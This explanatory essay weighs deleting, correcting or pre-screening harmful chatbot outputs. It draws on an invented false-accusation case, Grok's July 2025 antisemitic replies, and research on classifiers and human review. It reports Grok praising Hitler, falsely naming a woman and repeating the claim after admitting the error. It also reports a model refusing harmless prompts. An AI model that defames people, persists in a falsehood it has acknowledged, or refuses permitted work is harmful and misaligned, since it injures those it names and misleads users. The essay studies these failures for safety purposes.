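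The result about fame is bad news for Feld. If a chatbot falsely accused a senator of embezzlement, the correction would be news. Feld is the treasurer of a school charity, so hardly anyone outside her town would share a correction about her, and the parents who saw the screenshot might never hear of it. Memon and colleagues advise journals to work harder at publicising retractions of little-known work. A company whose chatbot has falsely accused an obscure person should probably do the same with its correction, for instance by writing to the news site that quoted the chatbot.

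### What people believe after a correction

Psychologists usually study the continued influence effect with a story about a warehouse fire. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* describes how participants read that a storage space may have contained flammable material. One group later learns that the space was empty, and another gets no correction. Everyone then answers questions about the fire, including its cause, and the researchers count how often the answers rely on the flammable material.

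Many experiments compare people who read a false claim, people who read it and then a correction, and people who never read it. The difference between the first two groups shows the correction's effect, and the difference between the last two shows the claim's remaining influence. In one experiment with 166 people in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, the uncorrected group relied on the false claim far more than the other two groups. The corrected group did not differ significantly from people who had never read the claim, so the correction seems to have worked almost completely in that experiment.

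Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove the effect of a false claim. The remaining effect was very small, with a correlation of 0.05 on a scale where 1 would be a perfect relationship, and it only just reached statistical significance.

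Mixing up the two comparisons can make corrections look useless. In a 2023 meta-analysis of corrections to false claims about science, Chan and Albarracin found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected that this average combined the benefit of a correction, counted as positive, with the false claim's remaining influence, counted as negative. An average of zero would therefore mean that corrections removed about as much influence as they left behind. By Butler and colleagues' count, about a third of the papers citing the result took it to mean that corrections have little or no effect.

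In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the pooling and disputed that count, but they also reported an effect of 0.39 standard deviations for corrections alone. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who gets such a correction believes the claim less strongly than about 65 percent of those who don't. The true effect may be smaller, because they saw signs that researchers leave some studies of failed corrections unpublished.

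Butler and colleagues interpret the figure of 0.11 more convincingly. For someone deciding whether to delete a post silently, 0.39 is the relevant figure, because a reader who sees the accusation and hears nothing more is in much the same position as the uncorrected group. The match isn't perfect, since these experiments don't include silent deletion. Most readers won't notice that a reply has gone, but those who do might guess that it was false or that somebody had something to hide.

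Laboratory results also apply only to people who read the correction. If a tenth of the people who saw the accusation see the correction, its average effect on the whole group falls to about a tenth of the laboratory effect, or 0.04 standard deviations. The company would gain more by getting the correction to more of those readers than by improving its wording.

### A correction that gives people something to believe

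Wording still matters in one respect, which is whether the correction replaces the explanation it removes. People remember events as chains of cause and effect, so without a replacement the story is incomplete. In the warehouse story, for example, the fire no longer has a cause. As *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* explains, people may then fall back on the false claim because it at least made sense of what happened.

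A statement that Feld has no conviction has the same weakness, because it doesn't explain the charity's missing money. If the charity has since traced the money to a bank error, the correction should say so. The company must not guess at an explanation, because it might wrongly accuse someone else.

Explaining that chatbots sometimes invent facts may not make a correction more effective. Two experiments in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* found no benefit from explaining that a false claim began as a lie or an honest error, compared with simply calling it false. Such an explanation accounts for the false claim but leaves the event itself, such as a fire or missing money, unexplained.

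Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim and when they fitted the audience's view of the world. They worked less well when people had heard the claim from a credible source or had heard it several times. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports an experiment with 435 participants that varied the credibility of both the original source and the person retracting the claim. The paper presents evidence that people judge events from a mental picture that a retraction only partly updates.

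This is another reason to use the chatbot's own account to correct the accusation. Readers who trusted the chatbot enough to believe the accusation most need the correction, and they may also be the most willing to accept it from the chatbot.

Repetition makes a false claim more familiar, so some companies might worry that a correction would only remind people of the accusation. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* describes how a familiar claim can come to mind without the memory that it was false. This is a stronger argument against leaving the accusation up by itself than against mentioning it in a correction. An earlier study had suggested that repeating vaccine myths to debunk them could backfire, but Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, in *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation*, failed to reproduce that result. Four experiments by Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021),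 in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, suggest that the exact layout of a correction matters little.

### Corrections written by the crowd

X's Community Notes system attaches corrections directly to posts, so readers see the correction along with the post. A volunteer writes a note about a post that seems misleading, and other volunteers rate it. The public sees the note only if volunteers who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful.

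Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, matched posts that received a public note with similar posts whose proposed notes stayed hidden. Notes cut reposts by 62 percent in the 12 hours after they appeared, but by only 15.3 percent over the first 36 hours of a post's life. The second figure is lower because the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, and half of the reposts had happened within about six hours. The researchers estimate that the reduction would have been 53.1 percent if every note had appeared two hours after the post. With a 24-hour delay, the reduction was no longer statistically significant.

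Findings on Community Notes seem to conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one analysis found a reduction in spread of about 61 percent, while another by the same team found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Timing and coverage help explain the difference, since a note can work well on the post that carries it and still barely affect the total if most notes come late and most misleading posts never get one. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), notes have historically appeared after roughly 80 percent of a post's engagement, and 91 percent of posts with at least one proposed note never show any.

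More recent measurements of the delay vary with what the researchers timed:

- For health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) gives a median of six to seven hours before anyone writes a note, and about as long again before the raters reach a verdict.
- ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. During two American hurricanes in 2024, only 10 percent of the widely shared false claims in its sample got a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.
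- Fortune (2025) reported a much longer average of 14 days, down from more than 100 days in 2022. A few notes that take months to appear can push an average far above the median.

AI systems now write some Community Notes. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports that 18 percent of AI-written notes reached the public between September 2025 and March 2026, more than double the rate for human-written notes. The AI writer in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) submitted the first note on 60 percent of posts. This shortens the wait for a draft, but people still have to rate it.

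Many users ask Grok whether a post is true without waiting for a note. On posts where they did so and a note eventually appeared, the median note came 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, and only 5.7 percent of notes came before it, according to *Fact-check?* (2026). A chatbot's answer is therefore often the first correction readers see, which helps only if the answer is right and otherwise makes matters worse.

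Crowd-written notes will rarely help with a chatbot's own mistakes, because a note needs ratings from many people who usually disagree, and few people see a typical Grok reply. But the company that runs the chatbot doesn't need those ratings. Once it knows that the accusation against Feld is false, it can post a correction under the reply within minutes.

### Authors who delete their own posts

A public note also makes authors more likely to delete the post themselves, which is well established, though the size of the effect is uncertain. University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* describes a study of 264,600 posts from 2024 and early 2025 that compared posts whose notes had just enough support to appear in public with posts whose notes just missed. Authors were 32 percent more likely to delete a post with a public note, and they deleted it sooner if the note appeared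 sooner. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues used a similar comparison and found that a public note raised the odds of deletion by 103 percent. If authors would otherwise delete 10 percent of posts, that increase would bring the rate to about 18 percent, while the Rochester estimate would bring it to about 13 percent.

The published paper, *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?*, attributes the effect mainly to social pressure and authors' concern for their reputation. Neither applies to a chatbot, although both apply to its developer. Deleting a post also removes the note attached to it, so anyone who returns to check the claim finds nothing.

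Deleting a post doesn't mean its author will stop posting misleading content. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after they received a community fact-checking note. They found no significant overall change in how much the accounts posted or what share was misleading. The quarter of accounts with the most misleading posts beforehand then posted about 10 percent more.

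By contrast, automatic deletion with a warning improved the behaviour of first-time offenders on Facebook. The two results are hard to compare because the corrections addressed misleading claims, while the deletions removed violent or inciting comments. Still, they suggest that public correction is a poor way to discipline people, even if it helps readers.

### Delete it, or leave it up with a correction?

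Every extra hour the post stays online brings new readers, some of whom will see the accusation and miss the correction. But deleting the post removes the one place where earlier readers might find out that the accusation was false. A company can delete the post and still publish a notice.

| Response | People who have already read the claim | People who would have read it later |
|---|---|---|
| Silent deletion | Learn nothing | Don't see the original, but may see copies |
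| Deletion plus a notice | Learn that it was false, if the notice reaches them | Don't see the original, but may learn of the claim from the notice |
| Correction beside the original | Learn that it was false, if they return | See the claim and the correction together |

The choice between silent deletion and a visible correction depends largely on how many people have yet to read the output. A rough calculation for Feld shows why. It assumes that a visible correction cuts further reading by 62 percent, as public notes did for reposts. For the effect on belief, it uses a survey by Twitter, cited in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), in which helpful notes made users about 26 percent less likely to agree with a post.

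If only 2,000 more people would have read the accusation after five o'clock, leaving it up with a correction would expose 760 of them. Since they would also see the correction, they would form about as many false beliefs as 560 uncorrected readers. Silent deletion would prevent all of these false beliefs. To do as well overall, the correction would have to reach about 2,200 of the 18,000 earlier readers, or 12 percent. If another 18,000 people would have read the accusation after five, the correction would have to reach more earlier readers than there were, so deletion would be better.

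Twelve percent may be too optimistic when most readers scroll past a reply and never return. It is more plausible if the company replies to everyone who joined the thread. But the company could also do that after deleting the accusation, so deleting it and posting a notice will usually be better than doing either alone. The main advantage of keeping the original is that links, reposts and quote posts lead back to its address, and not to a notice posted elsewhere. A platform could keep this advantage by replacing the text of a false reply with a short retraction at the same address, much as a journal marks a retracted paper.

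Deletion is clearly better than correction for some content. An intimate image, a home address or a threat does harm whether or not anyone believes something false, so a correction beside it would hardly help. The same is true of most hateful abuse, because an insult isn't a factual claim that a correction can refute. Deletion is also safer when somebody might act on an output before reading the correction, for example if a chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug.

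Visible correction works best for claims about public affairs that have already spread widely. If millions of people have heard that a vaccine causes infertility, deleting one chatbot's version prevents very little new exposure. Journalists and worried readers can link to a corrected original or check a screenshot against it, and keeping it up avoids a story about censorship. Where experts still disagree about a claim, adding context is better than deletion because the company might be wrong.

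A false accusation against a private person is harder to correct, because the correction has to name the victim. Some people would first learn of the embezzlement accusation against Feld from the correction itself. The company should delete the reply at once, post a correction in the thread and wherever else it knows the accusation has spread, and ask Feld before publicizing the correction more widely.

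## What happened when AI outputs were deleted

The best-documented deletion of AI outputs came on July 8, 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic replies on X for much of the day, some praising Adolf Hitler. xAI deleted many of the replies and also changed the software that had produced them. Only the deletion could affect replies that were already public, though news reports tend to treat the two measures as a single response.

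### Grok on July 8

On July 4, Elon Musk, who owns xAI, announced that Grok was much improved. xAI later blamed an update that went live late on July 7, Pacific time, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The table combines that account with the evening's timeline in Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025).

| Eastern time | Event |
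|---|---|
| July 8, about 2 a.m. | The faulty update goes live |
| July 8, morning | xAI notices the replies and starts looking for the cause |
| July 8, about 6 p.m. | The Grok account calls its earlier posts "an unacceptable error", and xAI pauses the chatbot at around the same time |
| July 8, about 7 p.m. | xAI says it is removing the posts and has acted to block hate speech before Grok posts |
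| July 11, late at night | xAI apologises and explains the cause |

One of Grok's deleted replies named Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with "anti-white hate". According to CBS News, the reply had already been deleted when Grok's account disowned it at about 6 p.m. Grok had posted it that same day, so it was up for less than 18 hours and probably for only a few. Even a few hours is slow for a deletion on X. Judging by the models, deleting a post after nine hours prevents perhaps a third of the further posts there, and fewer if copies survive.

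Many copies survived deletion. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, which collects accounts of AI failures, X users had saved screenshots of Grok's deleted replies. Blue Square Alliance, which campaigns against antisemitism, found that the screenshots spread rapidly on X and that many of the replies were circulating widely before xAI deleted them. By 6:44 the next morning, Semafor's *Elon Musk's xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025) was quoting Grok's comments on Hitler, its insults to the Polish president, and a poem threatening the Turkish president. Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok.

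xAI owns X, so it could have looked for the screenshots as well as the replies. Its statement that evening mentioned only removing "the inappropriate posts".

Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* describes a user who showed Grok a screenshot of its deleted Hitler reply and asked about it. Grok answered that the line had been a sarcastic jab at a troll and had since been deleted. Anyone reading the thread could then see the deleted reply again, along with Grok's excuse for it.

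xAI did not publish the replies' view counts or say how many it deleted, so we don't know how many people saw them. CBS News mentions "several" deletions, while Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* mentions "many" and describes one of the threads as widely viewed.

### What the deletions did to the record

Later researchers had trouble finding the episode. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from public conversations with Grok between March and early October 2025, a period that includes July 8. Software that detects abusive language flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09 percent, mostly for obscenity and general rudeness. It classed none as a threat or an attack on someone's identity.

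Those results don't show that Grok had praised Hitler. Migliarini and colleagues treat 0.09 percent as a lower bound because moderators may have removed the worst replies before the team collected its data. The software may also have missed some that were still up. In several replies, Grok followed a Jewish surname with "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme that looks like mild swearing to anyone who doesn't know the meme.

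The same data show roughly how unusual the famous replies were. Grok's replies averaged 39 likes and 3.7 reposts, whereas the median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had none of either. A few very popular replies can raise an average that much, and Migliarini and colleagues' sampling may also have favoured busy conversations. People replied to Grok much less than to other users in the same conversation, but they quoted it slightly more, at 0.68 quote posts per reply compared with 0.55. The comments in those quote posts stay up when the reply is deleted.

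### The woman in the picture

On the same day, Grok did to a real woman roughly what the chatbot did to Nora Feld in the invented case. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in the Texas floods "future fascists". Grok gave that name to a woman in a video screenshot, tagged an X account and accused her of celebrating the deaths.

The picture had nothing to do with the floods. NPR reporters, in a story carried by Michigan Public, found what appears to be the same video on TikTok as early as 2021, four years before the floods. The Forward describes the video as being about women in the military. The account that Grok tagged also seems to have had no connection with the woman in the picture.

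The post accusing Steinberg was deleted, but Grok kept repeating the claim. CBS News reports that users pointed out the mistake and that Grok admitted it several times, then went on referring to Steinberg, sometimes later in the same conversation. Deleting one post could not prevent this, because Grok could repeat the accusation a few messages after admitting it was wrong.

The statement about inappropriate posts did not mention the woman or say that the identification was false, so an acquaintance who had recognised her in the screenshot would not have learned of the error from it. Journalists corrected the error because the antisemitism had made the story national news, and Feld could not count on similar coverage.

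### What the repair achieved

xAI made several changes to the system. It removed an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, paused the chatbot's replies, took out the code it blamed for the episode and published the new instructions. It also said that it had begun blocking hate speech before Grok posted, which is a form of pre-publication gating.

The pause probably prevented more harm than the deletions, because deleting old replies couldn't stop Grok from posting new ones. In late August 2025, Grok was answering more than four million requests a week, or about 26,000 an hour. If July was even roughly similar, each further hour with the faulty update would have produced thousands of replies, any of which could have been hateful, depending on the thread.

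Deleting Grok's hateful replies may also have helped a little to prevent new ones. According to xAI, the update made Grok match the tone of the thread it was replying in, which led it to reinforce hate speech that was already there. If that is right, a hateful reply left in a thread would have made Grok's next reply there more likely to be hateful. The effect of deletion can't have been large, because the users' own posts were still in the thread.

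The update may not explain everything. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) quotes a Grok post from July 5, two days before the update, that presented the supposed overrepresentation of Jewish executives in Hollywood as a source of "anti-traditional" themes. Axios also cites Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who pointed out that Grok had used "every damn time" hundreds of times and that this was not new. A clean-up confined to July 8 would have missed the earlier posts, and removing the faulty code may not have fixed the whole problem.

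xAI had also made repairs before. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review. Less than two months later, a different change caused a worse episode. A developer can fix the cause it has found and still be exposed to the next one.

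Switching a system off is the surest way to stop it producing more harmful output, as long as it stays off. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016, after Twitter users goaded it into praising Hitler within a day of its release. The shutdown did not erase what Tay had already said, and reporters still mentioned it when Grok praised Hitler nine years later.

### Restricting a feature

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and its account posted the results in public replies. Deleting individual pictures could achieve little while anyone could get another within a minute. X limited the image tool to paying subscribers and later said that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing. Neither step could affect pictures that people had already downloaded.

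In the summer of 2025, Google was listing ChatGPT conversations whose users had created a shared link and ticked a box to make the conversation discoverable. Many of them apparently hadn't understood that this could make the conversations appear in search results. OpenAI withdrew the option and worked with search engines to remove the results, but web archives had already saved some of the pages.

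Removing conversations from search results could do more to limit their spread than deleting Grok's replies could. A post on X gets most of its views within hours, but a conversation may appear in search results for months before someone who knows the person in it finds it. Removing it from the results blocks the most likely way for that reader to find it, though they could still search an archive.

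### A deleted boast about GPT-5

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on 11 others. This was a human post about AI output, and it was wrong. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published.

The mistake was easy to make because the problems were listed as open. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the Erdős problems, said he had marked them that way because he didn't know of a solution, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. Yann LeCun of Meta and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind ridiculed the claim. Weil soon deleted his post, and other OpenAI researchers deleted or revised theirs and acknowledged the error.

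Seven months later, OpenAI announced a proof that actually settled an Erdős problem, and the deleted post came up again. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) quotes the post word for word, so deleting it did not make people forget the claim.

The deletion worked much better as an attempt to stop people believing the claim, because the article that revived it also told readers why it was false. A list of surviving copies can therefore make a deletion look less successful than it was. Most news stories that quoted Grok on Hitler probably persuaded nobody that Hitler was right, although they did repeat the abuse to the people it was aimed at. Copies that spread without an explanation, like the screenshot in Feld's parents' group, are the greater concern.

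### Three papers out of 722

The clearest case in which removal seems to have worked also comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents. An unreleased model wrote the manuscripts, which covered 372 unsolved problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had broken an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

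According to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), each withdrawn paper came with an explanation of the gap. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, for instance by repairing proofs and stating assumptions more clearly. A spokesperson said the company welcomes scrutiny, tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't fix.

A reader can understand the accusation against Feld in seconds and repost it immediately, but a mathematician may need days or weeks to check a long proof before building on it. Only one day had passed by October 7, so very little of that work can have happened. The proof took longer to take down than Grok's Hitler reply, but its withdrawal probably came much earlier relative to the harm it was meant to prevent.

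OpenAI also withdrew the papers that relied on the error. Most models of deletion assume that everything derived from a bad original is removed too, but most real deletions don't achieve this. It was feasible here because the papers were all in one place and it was known which ones depended on others, whereas nobody keeps a list of the posts that depend on an accusation.

There is still little evidence that deletion worked. Nobody has reported how many people read or downloaded the three papers on the first day. GitHub normally keeps earlier versions of a file, so the faulty versions may still be available. A wrong proof about an obscure geometric object might also have misled nobody even if it had stayed up for a year.

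A fast withdrawal only deals with errors that somebody has found, and finding them in 722 manuscripts takes a great deal of work. On the day of the withdrawal, a group of professional mathematicians who want to protect their subject from AI complained that they had never asked for these papers. They called the release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, shared the statement. The complaint is about the whole release rather than the three papers, but the release does burden outsiders, who do part of the checking that makes quick withdrawal possible.

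### Why successes are rarely reported

The three withdrawals are publicly known because OpenAI announced them. If OpenAI had removed the files silently and nobody had noticed, the removal would have worked just as well, but there would be nothing to report. A journalist needs a copy of a deleted output to write about it, and if a copy exists, the deletion at least partly failed.

Some of the Grok replies that Mei and colleagues could no longer retrieve after 48 hours had been quietly deleted, so there may be a great many such deletions. Hardly any can have been reported in the news.

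News coverage can make deletion look less effective than it is. Suppose a company deletes 1,000 harmful replies in a year, 995 disappear without leaving a copy, and reporters hear about some of the other five. Anyone following the news would conclude that deletion always fails. But counting all 995 as successes would be just as wrong. Most Grok replies stop at a few dozen views whether or not anyone deletes them, so many of those deletions would have prevented almost no spread. If a deleted reply never resurfaces, that alone doesn't show whether deletion stopped it from spreading or few people would have seen it anyway.

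### Judging deletion from famous cases

None of these cases includes a comparison. To measure the effect of deletion on July 8, researchers would need similar replies that xAI left up, posted at about the same time to a similar audience. Some of Grok's offensive posts stayed up longer, but they may have drawn fewer complaints, which would make them a poor match.

News coverage is a misleading substitute for the missing view counts. Newspapers wrote about Grok's replies because they were spreading, and then spread them further, to millions of people who don't use X. They also reported the deletion, which appeared in headlines from CBS News, Semafor and Bloomberg Government (*Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025). This doesn't mean that deleting the replies made things worse, since a decision to leave praise of Hitler online would surely have been a bigger story.

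Collecting many posts by the same rules avoids some of these problems. PPC Land (2026) reports that the non-profit CyberWell did this for antisemitic content made with AI tools, verifying 307 posts from January 2025 to February 2026 and comparing how platforms dealt with them. According to CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism*, the posts had more than 30 million views in total, and four fifths were on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. That is an average of almost 100,000 views each, compared with a median of 44 for a Grok reply. The two figures are not directly comparable, because popular posts are easier to find and one figure is an average while the other is a median. Still, they suggest that videos people make with AI and post themselves may reach far more viewers than most chatbot posts.

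A set like that can show which platforms remove more, but not how many views the removals prevented. The company that deleted Grok's replies also owns the network they appeared on, so it should be able to work out when each reply was posted, when it was deleted and how many people saw it each hour in between. Those figures, published along with the same figures for offensive replies that moderators found late or never, would be better evidence of the effect of deletion than all the coverage of July 8.

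## How checking before publication compares

After July 8, xAI said that it had begun to block hate speech before Grok posted it. Such a filter is one form of pre-publication gating. Others include human review, a pause, a ban on certain topics and release to only a few users. In Feld's case, the company had up to three minutes between the question and the public reply, which was ample for a software check but left very little time for human review.

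### Software that reads every output

The usual automatic check before publication is a classifier, a program that scores how likely each output is to break a rule. If the score passes a threshold, the system withholds the output. A lower threshold catches more harmful outputs but also blocks more harmless ones, so the rate at which a classifier catches harmful outputs is hard to interpret without knowing how often it blocks harmless ones.

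Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has published results for classifiers that look for help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to its paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 version cut the success rate of attempts to get such help from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, stopping 95 percent of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. It also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 percent of harmless queries and raised computing costs by 23.7 percent.

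The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), needs far less computation because most outputs no longer get the full check. A linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers Claude already computes while writing, screens every exchange. If the probe flags an exchange, a larger classifier helps judge the question and answer together. The probe can raise many false alarms without annoying users because a flag only triggers this second check, not a refusal. The system refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries in a month of real use and added about 1 percent to the computation required.

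Google DeepMind has a similar design for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a larger language model. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about AI chips, cites a result in which the larger model received only 8 percent of the traffic, and the combination outperformed the larger model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Screening can still take a lot of computation. At OpenAI, safety reasoning, in which a model works through a written policy before judging an output, has used up to 16 percent of all computation in some launches.

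OpenAI has also published catch rates for pictures and videos. The table combines Anthropic's figures with those in OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*.

| System | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs blocked | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude weapons classifier, 2025 | 95% | 0.38% | 23.7% |
| Claude weapons classifier, 2026 | No comparable figure | 0.05% | About 1% |
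| Sora 2 (video), six policy areas | 95.1–99.7% | 0.9–5.4% | Not given |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, standard mode | 96.1% | Not given | Not given |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, thinking mode | 87.5% | Not given | Not given |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, two models | About 93–95% | Not given | Not given |

The last row is calculated from the shares of test prompts that ended in a blocked image or an unsafe one. All the figures come from the companies themselves. OpenAI wrote its test prompts to provoke violations, so its figures don't show how often ordinary users encounter a harmful image or a wrongful block.

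A system whose filters catch a smaller share of violating images can be just as safe if it produces fewer of them. In thinking mode, where ChatGPT reasons before it draws, the filters missed one violating image in eight, compared with one in 26 in standard mode. But only 6.7 percent of the test images produced in thinking mode were violating, compared with 22 percent in standard mode. As a result, slightly under 1 percent of all test images in each mode were violations that got past the filters.

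A filter with a low average rate of wrongful blocks can still wrongly block some users often. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26 percent of those in a test for experts. A professional chemist might find a system with such a filter useless, even though an ordinary user would hardly notice the filter.

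These figures don't measure how well checking before publication would have protected Feld. A classifier can detect nudity in a picture or a slur in a sentence, but the accusation against Feld reads exactly like a true sentence about a real embezzler. Even for abusive text, accuracy is lower than the table might suggest. On two standard collections of harmful and harmless text, the models in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* scored around 80 percent on a measure that combines how many harmful texts a model finds with how often its flags are right.

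To check for false accusations before publication, software would first have to recognise that a reply accuses a named person of a crime, which current models can probably do well. It would then search for a source and hold the reply if it found none. This check should have stopped the reply about Feld, because no document accuses her. It would fail if the search turned up an article about a different Nora Feld who was an embezzler.

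### Human reviewers

People can check things that software can't, but they are slow. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Post Approvals in Online Communities*, studied 8,767 Facebook groups whose leaders began approving each post before other members could see it. The share of posts that members reported fell from about 0.75 percent to 0.10 percent. In similar groups that didn't make the change, it fell only from 0.78 percent to 0.60 percent.

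The average number of posts published in these groups fell from about 80 a day to about 30, partly because leaders approved only 63 percent of submissions in the average group and partly because members submitted fewer. Each published post got more comments. The share of their time in the group that leaders spent on moderation tools rose from about a quarter to almost half. In half of the groups, approval took more than 2.7 hours on average.

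Some Wikipedia editions hold edits by new and anonymous users until a trusted volunteer approves them. In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022), Tran, Champion and colleagues found that this system was very effective at keeping bad edits out of public view in 17 languages, and that only slightly fewer newcomers returned. The wait depends on how many volunteers there are. For edits by people without accounts, the median wait was two hours on the German edition, which has almost 20,000 reviewers, and more than 13 days on the Russian edition, which has about 2,400.

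An encyclopedia article can wait two hours for an edit, but few people would still want a chatbot's reply by then. Volume is a bigger obstacle. Checking four million replies a week at half a minute each would take more than 800 full-time reviewers, and half a minute isn't long enough to check whether someone has a criminal conviction.

Human review is more realistic for the few outputs that software can't classify confidently. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a downloadable filter, suggests blocking high-confidence violations automatically and sending less certain ones to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer. If software held back 1 percent of Grok's replies and each took ten minutes to check, the company would need about 170 reviewers, which is a lot but not impossible for a company with millions of users.

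### A pause before posting

The best field evidence on pauses comes from a randomised trial on Twitter. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) tested a prompt for users about to send a reply that software judged offensive. It asked whether they wanted to review the reply first. Users sent 69 percent of these replies unchanged, revised 22 percent and cancelled 9 percent.

Over six weeks, users who got the prompts sent 6.4 percent fewer offensive replies than a control group, and their total number of replies didn't fall. The trial included about 219,000 users, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect is much smaller than the share of replies that users changed, probably because a revised reply can still be offensive and because Twitter showed each user at most two prompts a day.

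The prompt worked by giving angry people a moment to reconsider. A chatbot doesn't write in anger, so a delay helps only if a person or a program checks the reply before it is published. A minute or two would allow a search for sources, for example. The company could also cancel replies still waiting to be published when it discovers a fault. At about 26,000 replies an hour, a ten-minute delay would leave about 4,300 unpublished at any moment.

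On July 8, however, xAI paused Grok many hours after the faulty update went live. A ten-minute delay before publication would have stopped only the last 4,300 replies, unless somebody had been watching the queue. It would also have delayed every harmless answer. There seems to be no field trial of such a delay for an automated account, so its benefit is mostly guesswork.

### Limits on topics, features and users

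A developer can block a whole topic instead of judging each output. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and had a less capable model answer them. The company expected to block many harmless questions but accepted this because misuse of biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic calls this a safety margin because it deliberately sets its classifiers to stop some requests that it knows are probably harmless.

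Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that users complained the model refused harmless questions. Anthropic had said the safeguards would trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. A session can contain many queries, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 percent in the table, but it shows how much more a broad gate can interfere.

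Limits on features are often easier to enforce. When OpenAI launched Sora 2, the system wouldn't make videos of public figures from a text description, and it blocked videos of other real people unless they had consented. Checking whether a video shows a real person is much simpler than checking whether it defames them. A similar rule could bar the chatbot from ever saying whether a private individual has committed a crime. That would have stopped both accusations against Feld, but it would also have stopped the chatbot from telling anyone that she had been cleared.

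Gradual release limits how many people see a failure before the developer finds it. OpenAI first opened Sora 2 by invitation, and in 2026 it planned to offer its Astra model's most advanced cybersecurity features to a group of testers first. Gradual release works well for common failures. If xAI had tried its July update on one reply in a hundred, the chatbot would still have posted about 260 replies an hour with the new code, probably enough to reveal the problem within a morning.

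Checking before publication works poorly for rare harmful outputs. If one reply in 100,000 falsely accuses someone, a trial of 10,000 replies has about a 90 percent chance of showing no false accusations. A slow release also keeps a useful system from people who would never have misused it.

Developers can't check everything their models write before it is published. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, they decide whether to add a filter, and the developer can't check what the model writes. In a private chat, the developer can check a reply before the user reads it but can't control where the text goes next. A short story about a treasurer who steals from a school charity is harmless in the chat. If the user puts Feld's name in it and posts it as news, only the platform where it appears could stop it.

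### Gating and takedown on one scale

Suppose a check before publication prevents a share g of the harm that a system's outputs would otherwise do, leaving 1 − g. With takedown, the company has to find a harmful output before it can remove it. If it finds a share d of the harmful outputs and removing each one prevents a share h of its harm, the share of harm left is 1 − dh. If the company does both, it can remove only what the check missed, so the share left is (1 − g)(1 − dh).

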